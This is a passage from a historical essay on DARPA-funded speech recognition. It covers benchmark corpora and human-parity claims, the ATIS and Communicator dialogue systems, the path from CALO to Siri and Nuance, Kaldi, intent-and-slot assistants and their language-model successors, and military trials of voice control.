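A system with a 3% error rate on this corpus could still make many more errors when a naval officer talked freely to it. The word-pair grammar allowed every pair of words that the patterns could produce, including the patterns behind the test sentences. When BBN tried the grammar on independent sentences, 22% of words were wrong, partly because it ruled out some of the pairs people used. With a statistical language model that ruled nothing out, 10% were wrong.

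TIMIT, recorded in the same period, was for studying individual speech sounds. Texas Instruments recorded 630 people from eight dialect regions of the United States, each reading ten sentences. Everyone read "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", which brings out regional differences. Researchers at MIT then marked where each sound began and ended. Systems are usually scored by the error rate for these sounds, which was about 34% for an early Carnegie Mellon system in 1989 and 17.7% for a neural network in 2013. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, counts TIMIT among the benchmarks that helped turn machine learning back towards recognising patterns in data.

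The next major corpus used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, which were too varied for a small grammar to cover. By early 1992, contractors had more than 80 hours of speech, nearly all of it people reading articles aloud. They could also estimate trigrams from about 37 million words of the newspaper's text. The tests used vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words. The best error rate with the larger vocabulary was about 12% in late 1993. A year later, the best rate was about 7% on a test that drew on several newspapers and did not limit vocabulary size. Part of the improvement came from larger vocabularies, since a recogniser always gets words outside its vocabulary wrong.

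The Broadcast News collection moved the tests to speech that had not been produced for research. Its first release, in 1996, had about 100 hours of American radio and television, including CNN and National Public Radio. A programme might switch from an announcer in a studio to a reporter on a bad telephone line, with music in between. NIST lists tests on this material from 1996 to 1999. The best error rate fell from about 27% in 1996 to about 13.5% in 1998. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a new series of tests from 2002 combined broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings, and also tested whether machines could tell who was speaking when.

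Corpora on this scale were expensive to collect and hard to distribute. In 1992 ARPA provided the money to start the Linguistic Data Consortium, with Liberman as its director. Universities, companies and government laboratories pay for membership and receive the corpora, so groups outside the DARPA programme could train on the same data as the contractors.

### Switchboard and human parity

Switchboard was the hardest of these corpora and stayed in use the longest. Texas Instruments collected it for DARPA in 1990 and 1991 to support work on both speech recognition and speaker recognition. A computer telephoned volunteers across the United States, connected two strangers and suggested one of about 70 topics. The corpus contains about 2,400 conversations among 543 people, totaling about 260 hours. As in ordinary phone calls, the speakers interrupted each other, restarted sentences and slurred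 words.

In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) compared the two on six corpora and found that machines often made over ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of people reading aloud. On Switchboard, he reported error rates of about 43% for machines and about 4% for people. Progress was then slow until neural networks replaced part of the hidden Markov model. In 2011, Microsoft researchers used a network with many layers to cut the error rate on a set of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

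In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity, getting 5.9% of words wrong on the Switchboard part of a NIST test from 2000, the same as professional transcribers. In March 2017 IBM reported that its system had an error rate of 5.5%, but said this was not parity because it had measured careful transcribers at 5.1%. Microsoft reached 5.1% that August.

Microsoft and IBM disagreed mainly about how accurately people transcribe speech. Microsoft had sent the recordings through its ordinary transcription service. IBM had several experienced transcribers work on them, with extra checking, and used the best result. If more careful work keeps lowering the human error rate, machines have no fixed rate to match.

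The test was also easier than its name suggests. IBM pointed out that 36 of the 40 test speakers appeared in the training data, in other conversations. On calls between friends and relatives from another corpus, IBM's system got 10.3% of words wrong, while its human transcribers got 6.8% wrong. The claims of 2016 and 2017 were therefore right for one well-studied set of calls and one way of measuring human accuracy, but they did not show that machines could transcribe conversation in general as well as people can.

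Switchboard can no longer measure much progress. In 2021 IBM got its error rate on the test below 5% and judged that this was close to the limit of what the test could measure. As of 2026, machines transcribe clean American English very well. Systems from 2023–24 did much worse on the dinner-party recordings that Jurafsky and Martin cite, though newer systems may do better.

### Why the tests worked

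Liberman gives three reasons for the method's success. It made funding possible, because a sponsor who remembered Pierce's attack on the field could see whether error rates were falling. It let researchers improve their systems in small steps, since they could run the scoring program themselves. He writes that people who had objected to two tests a year "began testing themselves every hour". The method also created a community whose members could understand and reuse one another's results.

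Shared tests made it easier for laboratories to check and use each other's findings. BBN found that giving each word one pronunciation worked better than giving it several, because extra pronunciations made different words look alike. It told Carnegie Mellon, whose SPHINX system, by BBN's account, improved dramatically once its designers removed the alternatives. Such a finding would have been much harder to check or transfer under the earlier ARPA programme, where each laboratory had its own task.

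The tests also attracted groups that DARPA was not paying. Pallett reported that volunteers from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom took part in 1993. *More than Marketing?* (2024) argues that clear goals and tasks made the field easier to enter. But newcomers still needed staff and computers, so in practice the tests were open only to well-equipped laboratories.

Liberman helped build this system, and some of the progress had other causes. BBN halved its error rate in the first half of 1988 after moving from specialised Lisp computers to Sun workstations, on which its rewritten programs ran about ten times faster. The extra speed let BBN use more measurements of the sound and try many more settings, and it used the shared test to see which changes helped.

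Researchers also had good reasons to dislike the method, which reduced their freedom. Liberman quotes the complaint that it was "like being in first grade again", with someone telling you what to do and testing you over and over. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), based on interviews with language researchers, describes the earlier DARPA funding as "patient money" that required no deliverables. One interviewee said that it paid for ideas that "just might be a breakthrough", and dated the agency's wider insistence on metrics to Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001. This suggests that speech researchers lost their freedom well before many of their colleagues did.

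Long-term funding also had drawbacks. It went mostly to a few well-connected laboratories, and Koch and Peterson cite an official history in which programme managers judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked. An outsider with a better recogniser had more to gain from a test than from this kind of judgement.

### Did one metric produce a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson mainly criticize the later effects of benchmarking. They argue that it rewarded accuracy over other values, such as efficiency or being able to explain a result. Once large neural networks scored best, the safest way to publish was to slightly improve the leading network. They call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture". They examined 90,000 papers from 14 conferences and found that work on deep learning grew rapidly after 2013 while work on rival methods stagnated.

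In their account, the monoculture needed not only benchmarking but also huge datasets, graphics chips and technology companies that could afford both. Many kinds of machine learning had flourished under benchmarking in the 1990s and 2000s, when no method was far ahead and journals still valued theory. A later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis between tests and large networks. The tests rewarded accuracy, which large networks were best at, and the networks were so hard to interpret that researchers had little else to judge them by.

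None of the 14 conferences specialises in speech, so the data are weak evidence about this field, which narrowed much earlier. Hidden Markov models dominated speech research from about 1989, long before any of the large companies' networks, until the 2010s. DARPA's tests probably contributed to this. A new method usually starts out worse than one that many laboratories have refined for years, so a group facing regular public tests has little reason to work on the new one.

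Yet the same tests helped to end that dominance. Neural networks first drew wide attention in speech through their scores on TIMIT and then on telephone conversations. Microsoft's 2011 improvement was hard to dismiss because specialists knew how difficult smaller gains had been. Common tests seem to make researchers quickly adopt whatever method scores best. This slows work on ideas that need years to mature, but it also lets a field abandon an established method within a few years when a clearly better one arrives.

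Another criticism is that systems come to fit the test instead of the problem. Orr and Kang mention a training collection for language models that contained examples from a well-known language test. Pallett warned in 1987 that trying many variants of a system on the same test sentences amounted to training on them. DARPA responded by keeping some recordings back for each new round and introducing a harder corpus when the old one became too easy.

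Many later benchmarks dropped these protections and put the test data on the internet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says such tests "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Their success is a fair reply to the claim that reused tests measure nothing, but it does not help a sponsor whose problem has no test. Although a defence agency did much to establish benchmarking, only about 2% of recent benchmarking studies concern defence, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*.

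## How did government dialogue projects lead to voice assistants?

A voice assistant has to act on a request as well as transcribe it. DARPA began testing that ability in 1990 with a new common task, the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), in which machines answered spoken questions about flights. A later programme, Communicator, extended this to whole telephone conversations. The assistants of the 2010s worked in much the same way, but the research led to these products less directly than DARPA's supporters suggest, and some of the central ideas came from companies.

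### A hidden human plays the machine

DARPA's previous corpus, Resource Management, consisted of sentences read aloud. For ATIS, researchers wanted people to ask their own questions, but no machine could yet answer them reliably. *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus* (Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington, 1990) describes how Texas Instruments used hidden people to simulate one. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment, after the man behind the curtain in the film.

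A volunteer sat in an office with a screen and a headset microphone and tried to solve a travel problem, such as planning a family reunion for relatives from three cities whose lifestyles were "economy", "high class" and "adventurous". The volunteer held down a mouse button to ask a question. In another room, one "wizard" typed the words, leaving out hesitations and false starts, while a colleague looked up the answer in an airline database. The words appeared on the volunteer's screen within a few seconds and the answer about 20 seconds later.

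Price (1990) explains in *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* that the wizards, unlike travel agents, could only retrieve data or send one of a few stock replies, such as a message that the question required reasoning beyond the system's abilities. These limits kept the volunteers' speech closer to what people would say to a real machine.

In eight weeks the team collected 1,041 requests from 41 sessions. About 18% contained a hesitation, false start or similar slip. The researchers had not told the volunteers whether the system was automatic. Afterwards, 22 of the 42 who answered the question thought that no human had been interpreting their requests, and eight thought one had. Some of the eight became suspicious because the system recognised badly garbled speech so well.

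Five laboratories then shared the work and collected about 14,000 more requests, according to Hirschman, Bates and colleagues (1992), in *Multi-Site Data Collection for a Spoken Language Corpus*. As the technology improved, real systems replaced most of the wizards. This was cheaper and more realistic, but the recordings now included people repeating themselves when a system failed. *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task* (Dahl, Bates and colleagues, 1994) includes a session in which a traveller asks for a morning flight from Milwaukee to Denver "with ground transportation". The traveller then repeats the request without the ground transportation and asks about that separately, presumably because the system had not handled both at once.

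### From a sentence to a database query

*The CMU Air Travel Information Service* (Ward, 1990) describes how Phoenix, Carnegie Mellon's ATIS system, stored the meaning of a request in a frame, a form with blanks called slots. Each slot had its own small grammar, which listed the ways of expressing that piece of information. The parser searched for phrases that fitted the slots and chose the interpretation that accounted for the most words, so the request did not have to be a grammatical sentence.

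Designers now usually call the kind of action a speaker wants the intent. If someone says "I'd like a morning flight from Boston to Denver", a system of this type goes through these stages:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognised words | I'd like a morning flight from Boston to Denver |
| Intent | List flights |
| Slots, in the speaker's words | From: Boston; to: Denver; departure: morning |
| Slots, in standard form | From: BOS; to: DEN; departure: 0000–1200 |

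The program then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. In simplified form:

```
select airline, flight_number
from flight
where from_airport = 'BOS'
and to_airport = 'DEN'
and departure_time <= 1200
```

If the speaker then asks "What about the afternoon?", the program can keep the two cities and change only the time.

Slots make some recognition errors harmless. Suppose the recogniser prints "I light the morning flight from Boston to Denver". Three of the nine words are wrong, a word error rate of 33%, but every slot is right. If it only misprints "Boston" as "Austin", the rate is 11% but the answer is useless. In a dry run in June 1990, eight months before the first official test, Phoenix had a word error rate of 44% and recognised only 3% of sentences without error. It still answered 39% of the 93 requests correctly, or 42% after Ward fixed three bugs in the output.

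Converting a request into slots can also lose information. Hirschman and colleagues print a session log in which someone asked for flights from Pittsburgh to Boston "on Wednesday of next week in the morning". The wizard shortened this to "pit to boston wednesday morning", and the query selected flights that ran on Wednesdays and left no later than 12:00. Dropping "next week" did no harm if the timetable was the same every week. One of the three flights in the answer left at exactly noon, which some people would not count as morning.

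DARPA's contractors used an existing design. Ward credits earlier Carnegie Mellon programs that handled ungrammatical text. In 1977, Xerox researchers described GUS, a program that planned air trips in typed conversation by filling the slots of a frame and asking about any that were empty. ATIS added a public test and large-scale use of spontaneous speech.

### Scoring an answer

A transcript has more or less one correct form, but linguists disagree about how to analyze a sentence's meaning. ATIS evaluations avoided this problem by comparing the data a system retrieved with a reference answer. Price writes that air travel suited this approach because there was a real database, the *Official Airline Guide*, and many people already understood the subject.

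The organisers still had to settle what many words meant. A rulebook called the *Principles of Interpretation* defined "early morning", counted a snack as a meal, and took "between X and Y" to mean "from X to Y". Often there was no right definition, and the organisers only wanted every laboratory to use the same one.

Early scoring also let a system succeed by retrieving everything about a flight, which was sure to include whatever the traveller wanted. From 1991, each request therefore had a minimum and a maximum answer. For "Show me flights from Pittsburgh to Boston", the minimum was the flights' identification codes. The system could add relevant details such as the airline and times, but including anything beyond the maximum made the answer wrong.

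Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1994), in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, report the lowest error rates for two years of tests:

| Requests | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typed, all answerable requests | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| Spoken, all answerable requests | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| Spoken, understandable alone | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Spoken, dependent on earlier requests | 12.5% | 17.5% |

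The 1993 test used a database of 46 cities instead of 11, and more of its requests depended on context, so its higher overall error rates do not show that systems had got worse. On requests that could be understood without context, the best system's error rate fell from 61% in 1990, when only Carnegie Mellon reported results for speech, to 8.9%. By 1993 most of the remaining errors also occurred with typed input, which suggests that understanding requests had become a bigger problem than recognizing speech.

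These rates leave out the requests that the annotators judged unanswerable, about a fifth of the 1993 test. The scoring also affected how often systems guessed. Until 1993, the penalty for a wrong answer was twice that for no answer. When ARPA's programme manager dropped this rule, developers changed their strategies and their systems rarely left a request unanswered.

The largest limitation of the official ATIS test was that it replayed recorded requests. In a real conversation, what a person says next depends on what the machine has just said, so if a system had asked a useful question, the recording would no longer have matched the conversation. Some laboratories had built systems that asked questions anyway. MIT's asked for the departure city if the traveller gave only a destination, but this could not count in its score on the test.

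### Communicator and whole conversations

DARPA launched Communicator in 1999 to work on longer exchanges. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 Communicator Evaluation*, the original goal was for a caller to plan a trip with three flights on three different days in one ten-minute session. The caller would also book a hotel and a rental car in each of two cities and dictate a voice message.

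The systems worked by speech alone, and many were mixed-initiative, meaning either side could steer the conversation. *The AT&T DARPA Communicator Mixed-Initiative Spoken Dialog System* (Levin, Narayanan and colleagues, 2000) describes one example. In such a conversation, a caller might say, "I need to get to Denver on Tuesday." The program finds the departure slot empty and asks where the caller is leaving from. If the caller replies, "Boston, in the morning", the program also fills the time slot, although it had not asked about it. It can then repeat the details before it searches, so the caller can correct it if it misheard "Boston" as "Austin".

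All the systems shared a software architecture based on one from MIT. A central hub passed messages between separate programs for recognizing speech, parsing it, managing the dialogue, searching databases and producing speech, so a laboratory could replace one program without rebuilding the rest.

Live callers replaced the recordings in the summer of 2000, when NIST paid people to telephone all nine participating systems. *DARPA Communicator*, by Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, reports that the 2001 evaluation ran for six months with eight systems, produced 1,242 conversations and included many more complex trips. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) reports 1,904 conversations across both rounds, so the 2000 round accounted for 662.

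Because no two conversations were the same, the evaluators could not compare each answer with a reference. They measured whether callers completed the task, and asked how satisfied they were. A method called PARADISE, which Marilyn Walker and others had developed at AT&T, then estimated what satisfaction depended on. It fits an equation of roughly this form to the data:

satisfaction = a × task success − b × recognition errors − c × time taken

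The values of a, b and c show how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. A developer can use them to judge, for example, whether an extra confirmation question is worth the time it takes.

Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002) found that the same increase in recognition errors reduced task completion about half as much in 2001 as in 2000. They attributed the change to better strategies for recovering from errors. That is plausible, since the developers had ten months between the two rounds to improve their systems, but the trips also changed, which may explain part of the difference. Some systems with only moderately accurate recognition also did well on task completion and satisfaction. The results supported the old argument for speech understanding, that a machine can be useful without recognizing every word correctly.

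Communicator's effect on products is hard to trace. Companies were already running spoken dialogue systems when it began. The telephone industry soon adopted its own standard for writing them, VoiceXML, from AT&T, IBM, Lucent and Motorola. Civilian projects such as Germany's Verbmobil were also studying spoken dialogue in the same years.

### From CALO to Siri

The best-known link between DARPA and a voice assistant is a different programme, the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). The agency launched it in 2003 to build software that could do some of the work of an executive assistant. SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, led PAL's largest project, CALO, which involved more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities and other institutions.

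CALO could gather the documents for a meeting, suggest slides for a presentation and keep track of what people had agreed to do. The main research goal was for it to learn these tasks from its user instead of relying on a fixed program. Each year DARPA tested how much the system had improved after a week of learning, and could end the project if the result was poor.

Brachman, Gunning and Burke write in *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020) that PAL "produced Apple's Siri". All three had worked for DARPA, Gunning had managed PAL, and the agency supported the article, so they had reason to put the claim strongly. Their more detailed account and a note by Adam Cheyer printed with it describe a narrower connection.

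Cheyer is the clearest link. Interactive AI Magazine (2020) identifies him as CALO's chief architect and later a co-founder of Siri Inc. Cheyer writes that the company's technical foundation was Active Ontologies, a lightweight toolkit that grew out of the effort to make CALO's parts work together. A developer described a subject such as restaurants as a network of concepts. Words in the user's request filled in the concepts, and the program could ask for anything essential that was missing. This is close to the slot-filling of ATIS. Cheyer's two co-authors on the 2007 paper about the toolkit were at EPFL, a Swiss university, so the toolkit may not have come only from DARPA's programme.

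Siri used only part of the CALO system and left out the learning that DARPA had mainly paid for. Brachman and his co-authors acknowledge that PAL's capabilities "went well beyond its commercial realization". As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI invested in a prototype for the iPhone and set up Siri Inc., which released its app in 2010. Apple bought the company within months and put Siri on the iPhone 4S in 2011. Siri's speech recognition came from another company, Nuance, and not from CALO.

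Cheyer also writes that today's assistants "would not exist" without DARPA's sustained leadership. This claim is much harder to support than his account of Siri's origins. Google put voice search on the iPhone in 2008, and several companies had the recognisers, phones and customers needed to build an assistant. Voice assistants would probably have appeared by the mid-2010s without PAL, though perhaps not from Apple first.

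### How SRI's recogniser and Dragon ended up in one company

Nuance also had roots in DARPA's programmes. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* traces the company to DECIPHER, a recogniser based on hidden Markov models, which SRI researchers presented at a DARPA workshop in 1989. SRI also used DECIPHER to collect ATIS data, and was the only one of the five laboratories to collect its data entirely without a wizard. In the mid-1990s SRI spun off a company called Corona, which soon changed its name to Nuance.

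People and technology moved to the new company. Michael Cohen, the first author of the 1989 paper on DECIPHER, co-founded it. In 1996 the stockbroker Charles Schwab began using Nuance's software to give share prices by telephone, and in 1997 the delivery company UPS used it to answer questions about parcels. Such a service needs few slots, perhaps just a company name or a tracking number. SRI says its software was the first of its kind that a major corporation deployed, but AT&T had been using a much simpler recogniser to handle operator calls since 1992.

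This is a stronger case of technology transfer than Siri, because the product did the same job as the research system. The company still had to collect speech from its own customers, who used ordinary telephones rather than headset microphones. Cohen joined Google in 2004 and led its speech research. Google's free telephone directory service, which opened in 2007, gave it many recorded requests to train a recogniser on. By then, a popular product could supply far more speech than any of DARPA's collections contained.

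Dragon Systems had a looser connection to its research origins. James and Janet Baker took the idea behind Carnegie Mellon's DRAGON with them, but they spent several years at other companies before founding their own, so probably little of the original code survived. Spicer writes that the makers of the Apricot, a British personal computer, licensed Dragon's software in 1984, making it the first personal computer with speech recognition. Dragon later took part in DARPA's tests and ran the Resource Management task on an ordinary 486 PC in 1991. Its NaturallySpeaking, released in 1997, let people dictate at about 100 words a minute without pausing between words. DARPA's programmes had given the Bakers an early place to work, and later some contracts and shared data, but the market for dictation came from offices.

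The two lines met through a series of takeovers. The Belgian company Lernout & Hauspie bought Dragon in 2000 and collapsed soon afterwards in an accounting scandal. ScanSoft, an American company, acquired Dragon's technology in 2001, then bought SRI's spin-off, Nuance, in 2005 and took its name. The merged company, which supplied Siri's recogniser, therefore owned technology from both Dragon and SRI, and it is difficult to say how much of the recogniser that iPhone users spoke to in 2011 came from either.

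### Kaldi and the summer workshops

Kaldi, a toolkit for building speech recognisers, made government-supported research available as free code. It began at a 2009 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University that aimed to make recognisers cheaper to build for new languages and subjects. The university's speech centre had run such workshops since the 1990s under Fred Jelinek, who had moved there from IBM. At each one, researchers from different institutions spent several weeks on one problem, which made it easier to share methods that would otherwise have stayed in one laboratory.

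The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was the workshop's main sponsor. Google, DARPA's GALE programme and a Johns Hopkins centre funded by the Defense Department also contributed. Kaldi was therefore not a military product, although military money helped to start it. The group's early code depended on HTK, a Cambridge University toolkit whose licence barred redistribution. Daniel Povey and others met again in 2010 at Brno University of Technology, in the Czech Republic, to write a clean replacement. They released it in 2011 under a licence that let companies use and change it freely.

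Kaldi came with "recipes", scripts that carried out every step of building a working recogniser from a standard corpus. Many of these used corpora from DARPA's programmes, including Resource Management, *Wall Street Journal* and Switchboard. A student or a small company could reproduce a strong result in days and then substitute other recordings. But some of the corpora had restrictive or expensive licences, so the recipes were often easier to get than the recordings they used.

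The toolkit was widely used in research and in products. The French company Snips, for example, used it in a voice assistant that ran on the device, without sending speech to a server. Snips could take over working code without hiring any of the people who had written it. The speaker manufacturer Sonos bought Snips in 2019.

### Intents and slots in the assistants of the 2010s

Commercial assistants such as Amazon's Alexa closely followed the slot design. From 2015, outside developers could add "skills" to Alexa. The developer of a travel skill defined an intent such as FindFlight, gave it slots for the two cities and the time, and wrote sample requests like "find a {time} flight from {origin} to {destination}". Amazon's software used these to train a model. When a customer made a request, the model chose an intent and filled the slots, and the developer's program received the result. If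 a required slot was empty, Alexa asked for it.

Google, Microsoft and Apple offered developers similar tools. Apple's SiriKit called requests such as booking a ride "intents" and had the app check each detail before acting. The main difference from Phoenix was that the companies trained statistical models to find the slots, whereas Ward had written a grammar for each one. Assistants also covered far more subjects. Alexa had more than 100,000 skills by 2019, though each was still a small system with its own list of requests it could handle.

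ATIS influenced the research behind these models more directly. Researchers marked the slots in several thousand of its requests and gave each request an intent, adding labels that the original test lacked. The result became a standard benchmark for neural networks, and the best systems now get over 95% of both intents and slots right. The test is easy by modern standards, partly because about three-quarters of the requests are to find a flight.

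The idea of an intent also has a commercial history. In the 1990s, AT&T developed How May I Help You?, a system that let callers describe a problem in their own words and sorted the calls into about 15 types, such as billing questions and collect calls. To route a call, the system had to identify what the caller wanted but didn't have to fill any slots. AT&T also took part in ATIS, so ideas probably moved in both directions.

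The design's main weakness for users was that they had to guess what the developer had anticipated. A travel skill with a slot for departure time might fail if someone said, "I need to be in Denver in time for lunch." Requests that combined two intents also often failed, much as the Milwaukee traveller's had in 1993.

### What language models replaced

A large language model can deal with the lunch request without any sample sentences. The developer gives it a description of a program it may use, called a tool, and the model works out what to send. For the traveller to Denver, it might produce:

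```
find_flights(from="BOS", to="DEN", arrive_before="12:00")
```

The model has replaced the hand-written grammar, the trained intent classifier and most of the rules for deciding what to ask next. It can also combine several tools in one request, or detect that the traveller never mentioned a day. Amazon began moving customers in 2025 to Alexa+, a version built on large language models, and Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini. By 2026 the leading consumer assistants were phasing out the older design.

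Direct speech-to-speech models have removed the separate recogniser and synthesiser. ChatGPT's first voice mode used three models in a row, one to transcribe the question, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. OpenAI gave the average delay as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o, announced in 2024, took in and produced sound itself, and responded in about a third of a second on average.

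Neither change has eliminated slots. The line of code above contains an intent, "find flights", and three filled slots, because an airline's database still needs exact values. A speech-to-speech model must produce the same kind of structured call when it books something. With Apple's newer system for connecting apps to Siri, developers also define actions and the details each one needs. But the slots now belong to the software the assistant operates, and they no longer limit how a person can phrase a request.

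Flexibility has also brought a new kind of error. Phoenix could misread a request, but every flight it listed was in the database. A language model can describe a flight that does not exist or report a booking it has not made. One way to catch such errors is to check the database. In 2024 the company Sierra published τ-bench, which tests text-based customer service agents on tasks that include airline bookings. One language model plays the customer and another has to help. The test compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. ATIS had used a human to imitate the machine and could not score a changing conversation. τ-bench can do so because its simulated customer responds to whatever the agent says.

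## Did the armed forces use the systems they paid for?

Siri reached the iPhone eight years after DARPA launched the programme it partly came from, but the armed forces waited much longer for voice control of their own equipment. In the early 1990s, two decades after ARPA's first speech programme began, Clifford Weinstein of Lincoln Laboratory asked military and government organisations across the United States what they did with human-machine speech. Hardly any used it in regular operations. He named two exceptions, training air traffic controllers and entering ZIP codes by voice at the Postal Service, a civilian agency.

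### Interest without use

Weinstein contacted or visited parts of the Army, Navy and Air Force, as well as the FBI and others, for *Military and Government Applications of Human-Machine Communication by Voice*, his 1994 survey for the National Academy of Sciences. Many of these organisations had tried speech recognisers in prototypes and gone no further, generally because they felt that "the technology wasn't ready yet". Weinstein thought this was partly because users had often bought commercial recognisers that were well behind the best laboratory systems, and had been discouraged by the results.

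Weinstein's method showed users' enthusiasm better than their need. He drew a grid of users and possible applications and showed it to potential users. Each generally wanted to fill in every box in their row, which did not require them to give anything up. ARPA and the Air Force paid for part of the work, and the people he thanked for their help included Charles Wayne of DARPA and Janet Baker of Dragon Systems, who had speech technology to promote or sell.

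These ties are a reason to discount his conclusion that there was now a "great opportunity" for military applications. But they make his main finding more credible, because someone in his position would have been glad to report successes. His survey could have missed secret systems, and it covered speech addressed to machines, not the monitoring of intercepted conversations.

### Talking to an F-16

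The best-known trial took place in the AFTI/F-16, a fighter that the Air Force and NASA had modified to test new technology. Its manufacturer, General Dynamics, began studying voice control for it in 1978 with the electronics company Lear Siegler. The argument was much like the one RAND had made to ARPA in 1974, that a pilot flying alone already has both hands and eyes occupied.

Rosenhoover's *AFTI/F-16 Voice Interactive Avionics* describes the design for the second round of flights. To change a radio frequency, the pilot held down a switch on the control stick and said "COMM 1" and then the digits into the microphone in his oxygen mask. Other commands changed the cockpit displays or selected a weapon. The recogniser compared each spoken word with templates, which were patterns of words in the pilot's own voice. Saying "COMM 1" also prepared the recogniser for digits. The designers divided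 the vocabulary into sets of no more than 25 words, because the manufacturers thought larger sets would make the system slower and less accurate.

A fighter pilot's voice changes in flight. In a turn at 5 g, the pilot's jaw and mask weigh five times as much as usual. The specified accuracy was 90%, with a goal of 95%. The specification allowed no loss of performance at 3 g, but a 10% loss at 4 g and 15% at 5 g. It described the effects of stress and anxiety as unknown. The test plan had pilots speak at up to 7 g, speak loudly, and speak while looking over their shoulders in a 5 g manoeuvre.

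If the template for a word stopped working in the air, the pilot could record a new one. He identified the word by a code number, and the code for a digit never contained that digit, presumably because a pilot whose template for "five" had failed could not have used "five" to report the problem.

Weinstein summarised the results in his earlier 1990 survey, relying on Major John Howard, one of the pilots. Speech recognition could reduce a pilot's workload, but did not do so consistently. Pilots whose words it recognised well became noticeably better at tracking other aircraft and navigating close to the ground. Pilots would not use it when accuracy fell below about 95%.

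That threshold is less strict than it sounds because a command contains several words. If a radio command consists of "COMM 1" and four digits, and the machine has a 95% chance of getting each of these five items right, about 23% of commands will contain a mistake. The pilot then has to look down and check the frequency, which voice control was supposed to make unnecessary. The pilot can instead use a button, which nearly always works.

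A committee of outside specialists had visited the programme between the two rounds of flights and toured the combat information centre of the cruiser USS *Long Beach*. Its report, the National Research Council's *Automatic Speech Recognition in Severe Environments* (1984), concluded that recognisers were not yet reliable under hostile, high-stress conditions. Until then, most speech systems had served "forgiving users in benign environments". The committee recommended a long-term research programme and some exploratory hardware, but called extensive deployment of the existing technology "inappropriate".

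Later official accounts differ in tone. NASA credited the AFTI/F-16 with demonstrating the operational value of voice command. Barry and Williamson (2004), in *Performance Assessment of DynaSpeak Speech Recognition System on Inflight Databases*, a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, wrote that the flights of the 1980s had shown that such systems needed significant improvements before the Air Force could field them. Howard's account supports both views. Voice control was valuable to some pilots some of the time, which was not enough to justify putting it into service.

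### Helicopters and an aircraft carrier

Speech recognition is harder in a helicopter than in a fighter. Helicopters are very noisy, and their pilots generally don't wear the face mask that keeps some of the noise out of a fighter pilot's microphone. People also raise their voices in noise, which changes how their words sound, so templates recorded in a quiet room may not match.

The US Army's avionics laboratory nevertheless got encouraging results. Its pilots used speech to control radios, set navigation equipment and operate a system for sending target information, which otherwise required a lot of typing. They generally flew a set course faster and more accurately when they controlled the radios by voice. Weinstein considered this only a demonstration of feasibility.

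The Army did not follow this work with an operational system, even though its own aviation staff had linked a collision to radio tuning. It never made voice control a requirement, because it believed that a recogniser had to work for any pilot without first being trained on that pilot's voice, and that recognisers of this kind were not yet robust enough. Weinstein thought the technology had since become robust enough, at least for small vocabularies. The Army's condition was reasonable, because crews change and a pilot may have to take over an unfamiliar helicopter at short notice. Former Navy sonar supervisors who tested voice control of their displays also complained about having to train the machine first.

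British researchers had a similar experience. In the late 1990s the government's defence research agency reported 98.5% word accuracy in noise and vibration like those in a Lynx helicopter. Flight International quoted the agency's claim that speech recognition was now "a tool that is ready for use in airborne applications". Years later QinetiQ, which took over much of the agency's work, was still conducting flight trials for the British Army in Gazelle helicopters, according to Speech Technology's *British Army Eyes Speech Recognition System for Its Helicopters*.

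The Navy's trial on the aircraft carrier USS *Ranger* had unusually senior backing from Vice-Admiral Jerry Tuttle, who asked for a system that would let the crew update records by voice as aircraft took off, landed, were armed or went in for repair. The microphone would always be open, so the recogniser had to ignore flight-deck noise and any words that were not commands. In November 1991 Navy engineers used a commercial recogniser in a laboratory demonstration for Tuttle, which Weinstein called "extremely successful".

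Tests on the ship the following February revealed several problems with how people interacted with the system. Weinstein thought engineers could easily correct them, but he reported no operational system two years later, and the Navy retired the *Ranger* in 1993. The case suggests that recognition accuracy was only part of the difficulty, since a recogniser that did well in the laboratory also had to fit into the work of a crowded deck.

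### Why controller training was the exception

Air traffic controllers learn to speak to pilots in set phrases. Traditionally, a trainee practised with a colleague, known as a pseudo-pilot, who played the pilots. By the early 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration's academy in Oklahoma City and a Navy school in Orlando had machines that could play this role. If the trainee said "Navy four one two, turn left heading two seven zero", the machine had to recognise the aircraft, the manoeuvre and the number. It could then turn the aircraft on the simulated radar screen and confirm the instruction in a synthetic voice.

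The restrictions that made other recognisers awkward to use were helpful in training controllers. A pilot had to adapt to the machine's vocabulary on top of his real work, but a trainee controller had to learn a fixed vocabulary anyway, and a machine that rejected loose phrasing helped him learn it. In a classroom, unlike a cockpit, a recognition error wasted a little time but endangered nobody. Each machine also saved the cost of a person to play the pilot.

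This tolerance for error was important because the early machines were not very good. Weinstein wrote in 1990 that the Navy's prototypes were generally not accurate enough for a graceful exchange with the trainee. He hoped that training systems would lead to operational ones, since every session could provide recordings of how people spoke to the machine. Entering ZIP codes must have been even easier, since they contain only digits.

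### Translating for soldiers

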